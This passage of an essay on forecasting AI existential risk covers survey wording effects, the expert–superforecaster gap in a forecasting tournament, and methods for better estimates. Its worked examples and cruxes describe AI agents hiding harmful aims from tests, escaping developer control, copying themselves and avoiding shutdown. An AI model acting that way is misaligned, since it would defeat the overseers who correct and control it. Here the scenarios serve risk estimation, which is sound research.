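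The models' answers also aren't directly comparable with the researchers'. The models received the survey question word for word, but the same message asked them to choose the most likely cause from a list of four, with examples such as engineered pathogens, automated warfare and deceptive AI. The researchers' question had no such list, which can raise estimates through the unpacking effect. Kauk used a single English prompt, so we can't tell from the study how much of the 10% depends on its wording. This would be quick to test, since models can answer dozens of versions in an afternoon. People who ask a chatbot about AI risk before making their own estimate may anchor on its 10%.

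### Which published gaps are too small to interpret?

Wording can explain a gap between two published numbers if they come from different questions, or if the same question affects two groups differently. The surveys of researchers suggest that wording can produce a twofold difference in medians. The XPT's AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction by 2100, while the AI Impacts respondents gave 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline. These figures don't show that either group is more worried than the other. The same applies to the language models' 10% and the researchers' 5%.

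When two forecasts answer different questions, a gap of up to about 17 years between their dates is hard to interpret. Metaculus's forecast of about 2033 for AGI is 14 years earlier than the researchers' 2047 for machines that can do every task, but the two use different definitions. The researchers' own 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 can't be dismissed as a wording effect, because the questions were nearly identical in both years. Even respondents given set years, the format that produces later dates, forecast an earlier date in 2023 than the combined 2022 forecast.

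Differences between very low estimates are the hardest to interpret. One skeptic might write 0.01% and another 0.00001%, a thousandfold difference, when both mean only that the danger is real but remote. The college graduates' answers changed by a much larger factor than that without any new information about AI. An estimate built from stages, such as Thorstad's 0.00002%, is easier to interpret because it comes with a probability and an argument for each step.

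The eightfold gap between the XPT's superforecasters and its AI experts is larger than any wording effect on the extinction questions in the AI Impacts surveys. Both groups answered the same question in the same format, so the format could have created the gap only by changing the experts' answers much more than the superforecasters'. Researchers could test that by asking both groups the question again and having them answer in odds.

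## Does bias explain the gap between worried experts and sceptical forecasters?

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the AI results lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these totals are probably swapped, because it also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the main AI questions. The experts worked on AI (about 30 of them), nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or existential risk in general.

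Participants made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, where they argued, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. On questions that would resolve by 2030, the organizers paid them for accuracy. The organizers also gave prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For questions that would resolve later, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

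In the table, extinction means AI reduces the human population below 5,000, and catastrophe means AI kills more than 10% of people within five years.

| Event | AI experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |

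Four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind. Each side has since accused the other of bias.

### The spread within each group

Individual answers differ far more than the medians do. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, so at least a quarter of these experts were less worried than the median superforecaster. About a quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more.

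The superforecasters disagreed most at the bottom of the scale. Leaving out those who answered exactly zero, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. At least a tenth of them gave a lower figure than Thorstad's 0.00002%. Apart from two much lower answers, the AI experts ranged from about 0.1% to near certainty. Some of the spread among tiny numbers may not reflect real disagreement, since the "1 in X" format moved the public's answers so far. But the AI experts included people at 1% and at 50%, who clearly disagree. Fully explaining the gap between the two groups' medians would still leave most of the disagreement unexplained.

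The gap also extends beyond AI. People who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for nuclear and biological risks too. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that the experts' median for extinction through nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55%, against 0.074% for the superforecasters. The ratio, about 7.4, is almost the same as for AI. So an explanation that applies only to AI, such as hype about chatbots or films about robots, is probably incomplete.

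### A search for confirming evidence

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), published a few months before the tournament, warned that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to this subject because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Karger and colleagues, who organized the tournament, later used the same idea to explain its results. They argue that the lack of movement in participants' forecasts would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that supported what they already believed (confirmation bias). People may do this more freely when no result will come soon enough to show they were wrong.

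Two findings fit this account. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were about the long run.

The first finding can be explained without bias, though. Suppose two people agree about AI progress until 2030 and agree that AI will far surpass human abilities by 2070. One thinks such systems would have a 20% chance of causing extinction, and the other thinks 1%. Because they disagree only about systems that don't exist yet, they will give nearly the same answers to every short-run question and very different answers for 2100, whether or not either of them is biased.

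Misjudging what other people think is harder to excuse, because knowing a lot about AI shouldn't make someone worse at judging their colleagues' opinions. The mistake could come from talking mostly to people who share one's views. But it is a mistake about colleagues' opinions, and any mistake about AI has to be inferred from it.

The same caution applies to the reciprocal scores. In both groups, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the fifth of AI experts with the best scores (only five people), the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% among all the AI experts. According to the institute's summary, superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. They were no better at predicting the experts.

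Part of the pattern may come from the scoring method. Most people assume to some degree that others think as they do. If most participants give low estimates, anyone with a high estimate who makes this assumption will overestimate the others' answers and score badly. If the typical estimate had been 30%, sceptics who made the same assumption would have scored badly instead.

Confirmation bias could affect the skeptics just as easily. Someone who puts the chance of a distant catastrophe at 0.0001% is as unlikely to be proved wrong soon as someone who puts it at 50%. This lack of feedback can explain why both sides kept their views, but it doesn't show which side's initial estimate was wrong.

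### Who took part

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members have long considered AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. If the organizers had recruited experts elsewhere, the experts' median risk estimate might have been lower.

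The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader version of this argument. They say that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that this belief makes it easier to imagine AI changing the world for the worse. In the smaller community of AI safety researchers, they say, a high p(doom) has become a way of showing commitment. They also suspect that forecasters as a group lean toward high estimates, because forecasting overlaps with effective altruism.

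That last suspicion is more plausible for some forecasters than for others. The Metaculus estimate in summer 2022 for a global catastrophe from any cause was about 30%, compared with 9% among the XPT's superforecasters. Scott Alexander suggests on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the Metaculus estimate is higher because the site is popular with people who already worry about such risks. But few of the XPT's superforecasters had any contact with effective altruism, and their estimates were low.

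Dropout may have made the experts even less typical. About 51% of them left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the institute's announcement suggested that joining a long tournament about the end of the world is a stranger thing for a professor to do than for someone who forecasts as a hobby. The experts who stayed might therefore be unusually open to unconventional ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The reader proposed checking this by giving participants a personality test, but without one the explanation remains a guess.

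A group formed by selection can still be right. People who study a danger and find it serious are more likely to keep working on it and to meet others who do, whether or not the danger is real. To learn how much selection matters, researchers could compare experts who had been to a meetup with experts in the same field who had not, but this would not show whether the meetups caused the worry or attracted people who were already worried.

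The nuclear estimates also fit this explanation poorly. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is well known among effective altruists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century at 0.1%. The XPT's experts gave a figure five times higher for extinction alone, which should be less likely than existential catastrophe. Effective altruism therefore probably does not explain their high nuclear estimate, and whatever does could also have raised their AI estimate.

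Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned the title by forecasting events up to about two years ahead, and the world usually changes little over periods that short. Someone who always leans toward "no big change" can do very well on such questions, but the same habit could be a serious handicap in forecasting a technology that changes quickly.

### Reliance on the status quo

The questions that have resolved show this handicap clearly. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that each group gave to what AI actually achieved:

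| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI systems reached the olympiad standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters underestimated it more each time. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' probabilities would make all four together about 65 times more likely than the superforecasters' would. But faster general progress would raise all four results at once, so the evidence in the experts' favor is closer to one or two independent surprises than to four.

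Sarma and colleagues describe a similar result from a contest run by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters on the site Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. They had seen their earlier forecasts fail, so a lack of information doesn't fully explain the continued underestimate.

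On other subjects, however, leaning toward the status quo helped. The XPT's superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, and the experts predicted 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. The experts expected too much change on both questions, and the superforecasters were closer.

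Across all 38 resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple assumption that nothing would change. Expecting little change was therefore a sensible default for the tournament as a whole, although it failed on AI.

By 2026, superforecasters had largely abandoned that habit for AI capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Over nine months, the superforecasters had also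 raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as the experts had. The superforecasters seem to have been correcting a mistake, although this panel's experts are not the same people as the XPT's.

Asking people to assume that AGI has arrived is one way to check whether expecting slow progress caused their low estimates of extinction. After the XPT, the organizers asked participants for the probability of human extinction if AGI exists by 2070.

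| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 2% | 0.225% | 9 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2 |

The first row covers only people who answered the later survey, so its medians differ from the tournament's. The questions also defined extinction slightly differently. Even so, if doubts about AGI were the main reason for the gap, assuming AGI should have closed most of it, but the ratio fell only from 9 to 6. Allowing another century made a bigger difference, which suggests that the groups disagreed more about how soon AI could be fatal than about whether it could be.

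The sceptics' poor record of forecasting benchmarks is therefore a good reason to discount their predicted dates for advanced AI, but a weaker reason to discount their view of what happens afterwards. Individual scores support this, since forecasters who were more accurate on the resolved questions were neither more nor less worried about the long run.

People with good forecasting records don't always give low estimates. Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters known for strong results, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. A takeover wouldn't necessarily kill anyone, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the XPT's. Still, the difference is too large to support a general claim that skilled forecasters consider the danger remote.

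The two groups now agree about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, the median expert gave 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Someone can think the smaller event is likely and the larger one is remote, because a disaster that kills 50 people might lead governments to prevent anything worse.

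### Eight weeks of argument

The lack of agreement in the XPT could mean that participants hadn't argued enough. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organizers spread the discussion over 59 questions. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also said that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress as hype, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Another participant said that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning, and that most of his dozen teammates were anonymous.

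The institute then tried again with fewer people, on AI risk alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 between 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others connected with effective altruism had recommended the concerned experts, so the organizers had chosen the two sides because they disagreed.

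They defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse meant that the world's population stayed below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which AI permanently takes control but people live on comfortably, which some in the concerned group might consider an existential catastrophe.

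During the debate, the concerned participants' median estimate of the risk by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate itself caused little of even this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to the danger after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement, different expectations for the next few years, different expectations for the longer run, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

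They found moderate evidence against poor engagement as an explanation for the disagreement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarize the other's arguments well. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no sign that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. It is hard to be sure of that from one group of 22 people, but misunderstanding was clearly not the main problem.

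Different expectations for the next few years also explained little of the gap. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer would be expected to reduce the median pair's disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or roughly 5%.

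The figure is so small partly because the skeptics thought the finding was unlikely. They gave it about a 1% chance, and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%. That tenfold increase is a strong response to evidence, but a 1% chance of a 0.9-point rise adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the change they expected. The skeptics could therefore have a low expected change and still be open to persuasion.

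Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this mattered more likely because people would take a respected colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence than because they felt pressure to conform, though either would produce the same answer. If conformity is the reason, the 11 people on each side represent far fewer than 11 independent opinions.

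The concerned group and the sceptics differed most over timing. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with the concerned giving this a median probability of 88% and the sceptics 90%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that at least one of a wider set of bad outcomes would occur within the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

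That agreement may be partly due to how the question was asked. The survey split the bad outcomes into several mutually exclusive ones, and such lists inflated the estimates of Tetlock's "foxes", whom superforecasters resemble. If the skeptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100. They put existential catastrophe by then at 0.12%, about 20 times lower. The narrower definition of existential catastrophe may explain much of this difference, and an expectation that most of the danger lies in later centuries could explain the rest.

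Some of the disagreement came from broader views about the world. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned assumed that more intelligent species often wipe out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The concerned were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior demonstrated. Distrust of long arguments protects people from being persuaded by a merely plausible story, but it can also lead them to discount a sound argument because it has many steps.

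Public debates show a similar pattern. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what, and much less in their values. Across all the topics studied, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. This small difference gives little support to critics who say that the case for danger depends on an unusually long chain of assumptions. However, the study covers only the reasons people gave in public, and someone who reached a view through fear or loyalty might also defend it with forecasts.

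### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should disregard all such probabilities, from either group, because a policymaker who restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept. A probability can rest on the record of similar past events, as it does in car insurance, but nothing like human extinction caused by AI has ever happened. It can also rest on a well-tested theory, as with asteroids, where scientists can use the frequency of small impacts to estimate that of large ones, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves the forecaster's personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

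They argue that a forecaster's track record can't fill the gap, because errors about rare events barely affect ordinary scores. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule.

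This number is so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck in the questions drowns out the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. If every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, the better forecaster's average lead per question would be about 0.0025, with a variance of about the same size. The number of questions needed for 95% confidence would then be roughly

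1.645² / 0.0025 ≈ 1,080

Researchers could run a study of that size, but it would show only who is good at judging rare events in general. That falls short of what Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, because skill at estimating the odds of lightning strikes or plane crashes might not carry over to AI.

They also argue that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Someone unsure whether the risk is 0.01% or 10% will therefore report a number toward the top of the range. But if the two are equally likely, the correct probability is their average, about 5%, so a forecaster who reports 5% is not exaggerating.

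If anyone did use the numbers, Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer those from the superforecasters over those from the experts, because earlier research found that trained forecasters outperform subject experts. Results from the XPT's resolved questions have since weakened that argument. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the experts did better on the AI questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader asked how they can be confident about the effect of restrictions if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether the policies shouldn't also work well if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor promise to defend the claim about restrictions later. The second question is harder to answer, because a policy that is best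 when the risk is negligible may be a poor one when the risk is high.

Another reader raised a problem for both sides. A government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, but a single p(doom) doesn't show what precautions people are assumed to be taking already. Even the risk without any precautions is hard to define, because companies try to make AI controllable as part of making a useful product.

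Karger defends publishing the estimates. He told Rodriguez that policymakers who hold hearings on AI risk already assume the risk is big enough to matter, but rarely say how big they think it is. Published figures give people something definite to disagree with, as regular surveys of inflation forecasts do. He accepts part of the criticism. He doubts that officials will or should rely on an unexplained number from strangers, and he says nobody yet knows how best to ask for very low probabilities. He and his critics still disagree about whether a rough number with its reasons attached is better than no number.

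The choice between the two groups' numbers may matter less for policy than the size of the gap suggests. When XPT participants divided a hypothetical extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance. That would not hold for every policy, because a government might be willing to halt AI development if the risk were 25% but not if it were 0.1%.

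### Accusing only the other side

In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive and leave them out because, in their view, people who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof. That rule can't show whether an estimate is too high, though it may be a fair way to decide who has to justify a law. Critch, by contrast, left overestimation out of his list of biases. Anyone who read only one of these lists would think that all the biases shift estimates in the same direction.

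Alexander's reaction to the XPT shows how hard it is to be even-handed about one's own view. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and he accepted that the tournament had removed his usual excuses for disagreeing with experts. He lowered his estimate only to 20–25%, mainly because McCluskey's account had convinced him that the skeptics' arguments were poor. He joked that he was following the example of the tournament's participants, who had refused to defer to one another. He may be right about the arguments, but a skeptic who dismisses the concerned experts because their arguments sound like science fiction is reasoning the same way.

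Yudkowsky has warned that learning about biases can give people new grounds for rejecting arguments they dislike. Unless they look equally hard for the same faults in arguments they like, they can end up more confident but no more accurate. By that standard, a critic who brings up the experts' effective altruism meetups should also mention that superforecasters gave the olympiad result a 2.3% chance, and anyone who brings up the olympiad should also mention the forecasts of hydrogen prices.

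## Which methods reduce these errors?

Forecasters who look for bias on both sides still need a way to choose a number. Six more practical methods might help, but most of the evidence for them comes from subjects other than AI.

| Method | Errors it targets | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the whole and its stages | Weak conditioning, missing routes | General-knowledge questions |
| Break down the safe outcome too | Framing around one outcome | No direct test |
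| Give each stage a range and simulate | False precision, overlooked links between stages | In use for AI misuse, but nobody can score the results yet |
| Ask in several wordings and formats | Framing, anchoring | Surveys on AI risk show the problem, but not that this solves it |
| Combine independent forecasters | Individual mistakes | Questions resolving within about three years, some of them on AI |
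| Build conditional trees | Overreaction to news, confirmation bias | A small study on extinction from AI by 2100 |

### Estimating the whole and its stages

The forecaster estimates the probability of the catastrophe directly before seeing any stages, then estimates the probability of each stage, multiplies these together and tries to explain any gap between the two results. A persuasive story can inflate the direct estimate. The product can be too low if the forecaster doesn't fully account for how earlier stages affect later ones, or leaves out a route to the catastrophe. A large gap is therefore a reason to check for these mistakes.

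Experiments have had mixed results on whether breaking a problem into parts makes estimates more accurate. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had 280 people estimate quantities either directly or by estimating parts that the researchers then multiplied. For the yearly number of car accidents in the United States, estimating the parts reduced the typical error from a factor of 93 to a factor of 1.9. Breaking the problem down helped with five of the six very large quantities, but it gave worse answers for three of the four smaller ones. For the yearly number of Argentine immigrants, the typical error rose from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47, because the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole and the errors compounded, just as multiplying two estimates that are each 20% too high gives a product that is 44% too high.

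Other studies also disagree about whether estimating a quantity in parts improves accuracy. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2014) summarizes MacGregor's review of three experiments with 31 very uncertain quantities, in which estimating the parts and multiplying them cut the typical error by 36%, 50% and 67%. But Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, found no significant gain in accuracy or calibration, even when people chose the parts themselves. Direct estimates tended to be too low, while estimates built from parts tended to be too high.

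All of these experiments used quantities, such as sales or accidents. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher tested probabilities in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), using 32 general-knowledge questions and graduate business students. The students gave some probabilities directly and built others from a related event, B, using the formula

P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B)

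The second method gave more accurate answers, which varied less when students repeated the questionnaire. It also reduced random errors and led to fewer extreme answers.

This result is weaker evidence for multiplying stages than it seems. The formula produces a weighted average, so a mistake in one part has a limited effect on the total. A chain of stages leaves out the second half of the formula because it assumes that the catastrophe can't happen if a stage fails. That leaves only a product, in which errors compound. The experiment is therefore better evidence for keeping the second half, by also estimating how likely the catastrophe would be if the stage did not happen. That estimate includes the routes to the catastrophe that a chain leaves out.

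Suppose a forecaster directly estimates a 15% chance that people will permanently lose control to AI by 2050. The forecaster then considers four stages, each conditional on the ones before:

1. Companies deploy AI agents capable enough to take control (60%).
2. Some of these agents have harmful aims that tests miss (40%).
3. The agents escape their developers' control (50%).
4. People never regain control (50%).

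The product is 6%, well below 15%. Looking for the reason, the forecaster notices that by the fourth stage the agents have already defeated their developers' security, and raises that stage to 70%. The product becomes 8.4%. The forecaster also realizes that people might gradually hand over control to agents that nobody had reason to distrust, and gives this a 3% chance if the chain fails. The total is now

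0.084 + 0.916 × 0.03 ≈ 11%

If the forecaster can find no reason for the remaining four points, the direct estimate should probably come down. Averaging 6% and 15% would have been easier, but it would have left both mistakes in the chain undiscovered. MacGregor and Armstrong mention an experiment in which people with two conflicting estimates tended to average them.

### Breaking down the safe outcome too

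Soares and Lifland both worried that a chain of steps leading to catastrophe makes people neglect what safety would require. A forecaster can check for this by estimating the probability of each way people could still be in control in 2050, without looking back at the estimates for catastrophe. The two totals should add up to 100%. The check is useless if the forecaster gets the second total by subtracting the first from 100%.

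In the example, the forecaster might give a 36% chance that nobody deploys such agents and a 30% chance that the agents' aims are acceptable or that tests catch the harmful ones. Successful containment gets 10%, and regaining control after an escape gets 3%. These safe outcomes total 79%, and adding the 11% for catastrophe makes 90%, so ten points are missing. The probability of catastrophe could be anywhere from 11% to 21%, depending on how many of those points belong to it. Scaling both totals up proportionally to reach 100% gives about 12% for catastrophe, but that assumes the forecaster underestimated both by the same factor.

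A total above 100% would suggest the opposite problem, perhaps because of the unpacking effect. A total of exactly 100% is only weakly reassuring, since an overestimate on one side can offset an underestimate on the other.

The number of outcomes listed also affects the estimate. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, by Fox and Clemen, shows that people's answers drift toward giving every listed event an equal share. Suppose someone who believes the risk is 5% moves a fifth of the way toward equal shares. They will say 14% if the list contains only "catastrophe" and "safety", and 8% if it contains catastrophe and four ways of staying safe. A careful forecaster would therefore try more than one list. So far, though, the only support for this method is arithmetic and experiments on other topics.

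### Giving each stage a range

A forecaster who writes 50% for a stage might have strong evidence that the chance is 50%, or might have no idea. To show which, the forecaster can give a range of possible values and say how likely each is. A computer then repeatedly draws a value for each stage and multiplies them together, as in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for criminals who use AI in cyberattacks, in which analysts fit a curve to experts' estimates for each step and simulate the yearly damage.

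If the computer picks the value for each stage independently, the average product, which is the probability of catastrophe, stays the same, so the forecaster learns only how uncertain the answer is. The method is more useful when one unknown fact affects several stages. In the example, it might be how hard it is to give AI the aims its developers want:

| Stage | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard | Average |
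|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Harmful aims missed | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Escape | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Control never regained | 55% | 85% | 70% |

If easy and hard alignment are equally likely, the chain's probability is

½ × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.55 + ½ × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.85 ≈ 11.7%

instead of 8.4%. The difference shows that the forecaster had not conditioned enough. If tests miss harmful aims, the chance that alignment is hard rises from 50% to 75%, so the next stage should get 60% instead of 50%, and the last should get 81% instead of 70%. Adding the 3% chance of gradual loss of control brings the total to about 14%.

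The correction could also lower the estimate. If hard alignment made developers so careful that the last two stages took their lower values, and easy alignment made them careless, the chain's probability would be only 6.5%.

According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models of AI risk treat the steps as independent, an assumption their builders can rarely justify. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware avoid detection. However, the number of pairs that might be related grows from 10 for five steps to 45 for ten. Accounting for these relationships requires a guess for each pair, and the guesses can add more uncertainty than they remove. This is a good reason to use short chains, or to link the steps through one shared cause, as the table does.

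### Asking in several ways

Because wording and number format can change people's answers so much, a researcher can ask the same question in several forms. Armstrong and colleagues recommend testing different wordings and combining the responses. In their example from 1940, 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 39% did when the question mentioned letting radicals hold meetings. But they list no experiments that measured whether combining wordings makes forecasts more accurate.

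When probabilities are very small, the result can depend heavily on how they are combined. The college graduates' two medians for extinction from AI were 2% and 1 in 30 million. Their ordinary average is about 1%, while their geometric mean is about 1 in 39,000, and neither is obviously right. A better use of the two formats is to show people both of their answers and ask which they would defend. Someone who gave 2% could consider whether they really think extinction from AI is thousands of times more likely than dying from lightning. Researchers haven't yet tested whether this improves people's answers about AI risk.

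### Combining forecasters

Taking the average or median of several forecasts cancels out some individual mistakes. Across seven studies that Armstrong and colleagues cite, the combined forecasts of between 4 and 79 experts had 12% less error than the typical expert's. In the XPT, taking medians improved accuracy on the resolved questions by about one standard deviation, far more than the gap between the most and least accurate groups.

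The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events between 2011 and 2015. In a review of the project, AI Impacts reports that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals and that about an hour of training improved accuracy in every year. Of the techniques taught, only looking at how often similar events had happened before was clearly linked to better forecasts. But most of the project's questions concerned events less than a year away, and AI Impacts accepts that the results are not direct evidence about long-range AI questions. Similar past events are also harder to find for an AI catastrophe.

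A median can't remove an error that most forecasters share, such as the XPT participants' underestimates of AI progress. The Good Judgment Project also adjusted its combined forecast by pushing it away from 50%. The reasoning is that each person knows something different, so the group should be more confident than its typical member. One way to do this is to raise the odds to a power. For example, a power of 1.5 would turn a 5% risk of AI catastrophe into 1.2%. But if the forecasters have all read the same essays, they don't have much separate knowledge to justify such a change.

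Organizers should collect everyone's estimates before any discussion, so that people don't copy one another. In the Delphi method, forecasters then see a summary of the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and revise their own. Armstrong and colleagues cite a review in which Delphi was more accurate than a single round of answers in 12 of 16 studies and less accurate in two. When a scenario has several stages, each forecaster should multiply their own probabilities for the stages, and organizers should take the median of those products, because multiplying the group's median for each stage can give a different result.

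### Choosing questions that should change the estimate

A conditional tree is a set of near-term questions, chosen for how much their answers should change a long-run estimate. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as in the XPT. Each person named events that they considered at least 10% likely and that would substantially change their answer. The researchers turned these into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be with and without it.

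A question is informative if forecasters expect the answer to move them. Suppose someone puts the risk at 1%, and an event with a 10% chance would raise that to 5%. For the estimates to be coherent, it must fall to about 0.56% if the event doesn't happen. The average change is then

0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.44 ≈ 0.8 percentage points

An event that would raise the risk to 50% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening changes the risk estimate by about 0.1 percentage points on average. The first question is more worth following, even though this event would be more dramatic.

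Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. For the superforecasters, the most informative new question was whether AI would cause many deaths and governments would respond ineffectively. The popular questions are an easy comparison, though, because nobody had chosen them for this purpose. The ratio is also very uncertain because it comes from eight people answering quickly.

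This study did use a long-range AI question, but it measured how much people expected to change their minds, not whether they became more accurate. People are often poor at predicting how they will react to evidence. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as the questions resolve, whether the forecasters update as they said they would. Writing down the planned change in advance could help with confirmation bias, because a forecaster who ignored an unwelcome result would have to explain why. Some of the questions are open to the public in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

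Forecasters may disagree about whether an event should raise or lower their estimates of risk. The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if AI systems did something like freezing the assets of 1% of a country's people for over a year. In an online discussion of the study, a reader objected that such a warning might frighten governments into acting. The researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that in their adversarial collaboration, a group that included many of the same people had expected deadly warning events to lower the risk.

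People who disagree may also divide up the problem differently, as *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out, so a single tree may not suit everyone. The paper suggests putting one's own probabilities into someone else's tree to see what result they give.

### Methods from engineering and insurance

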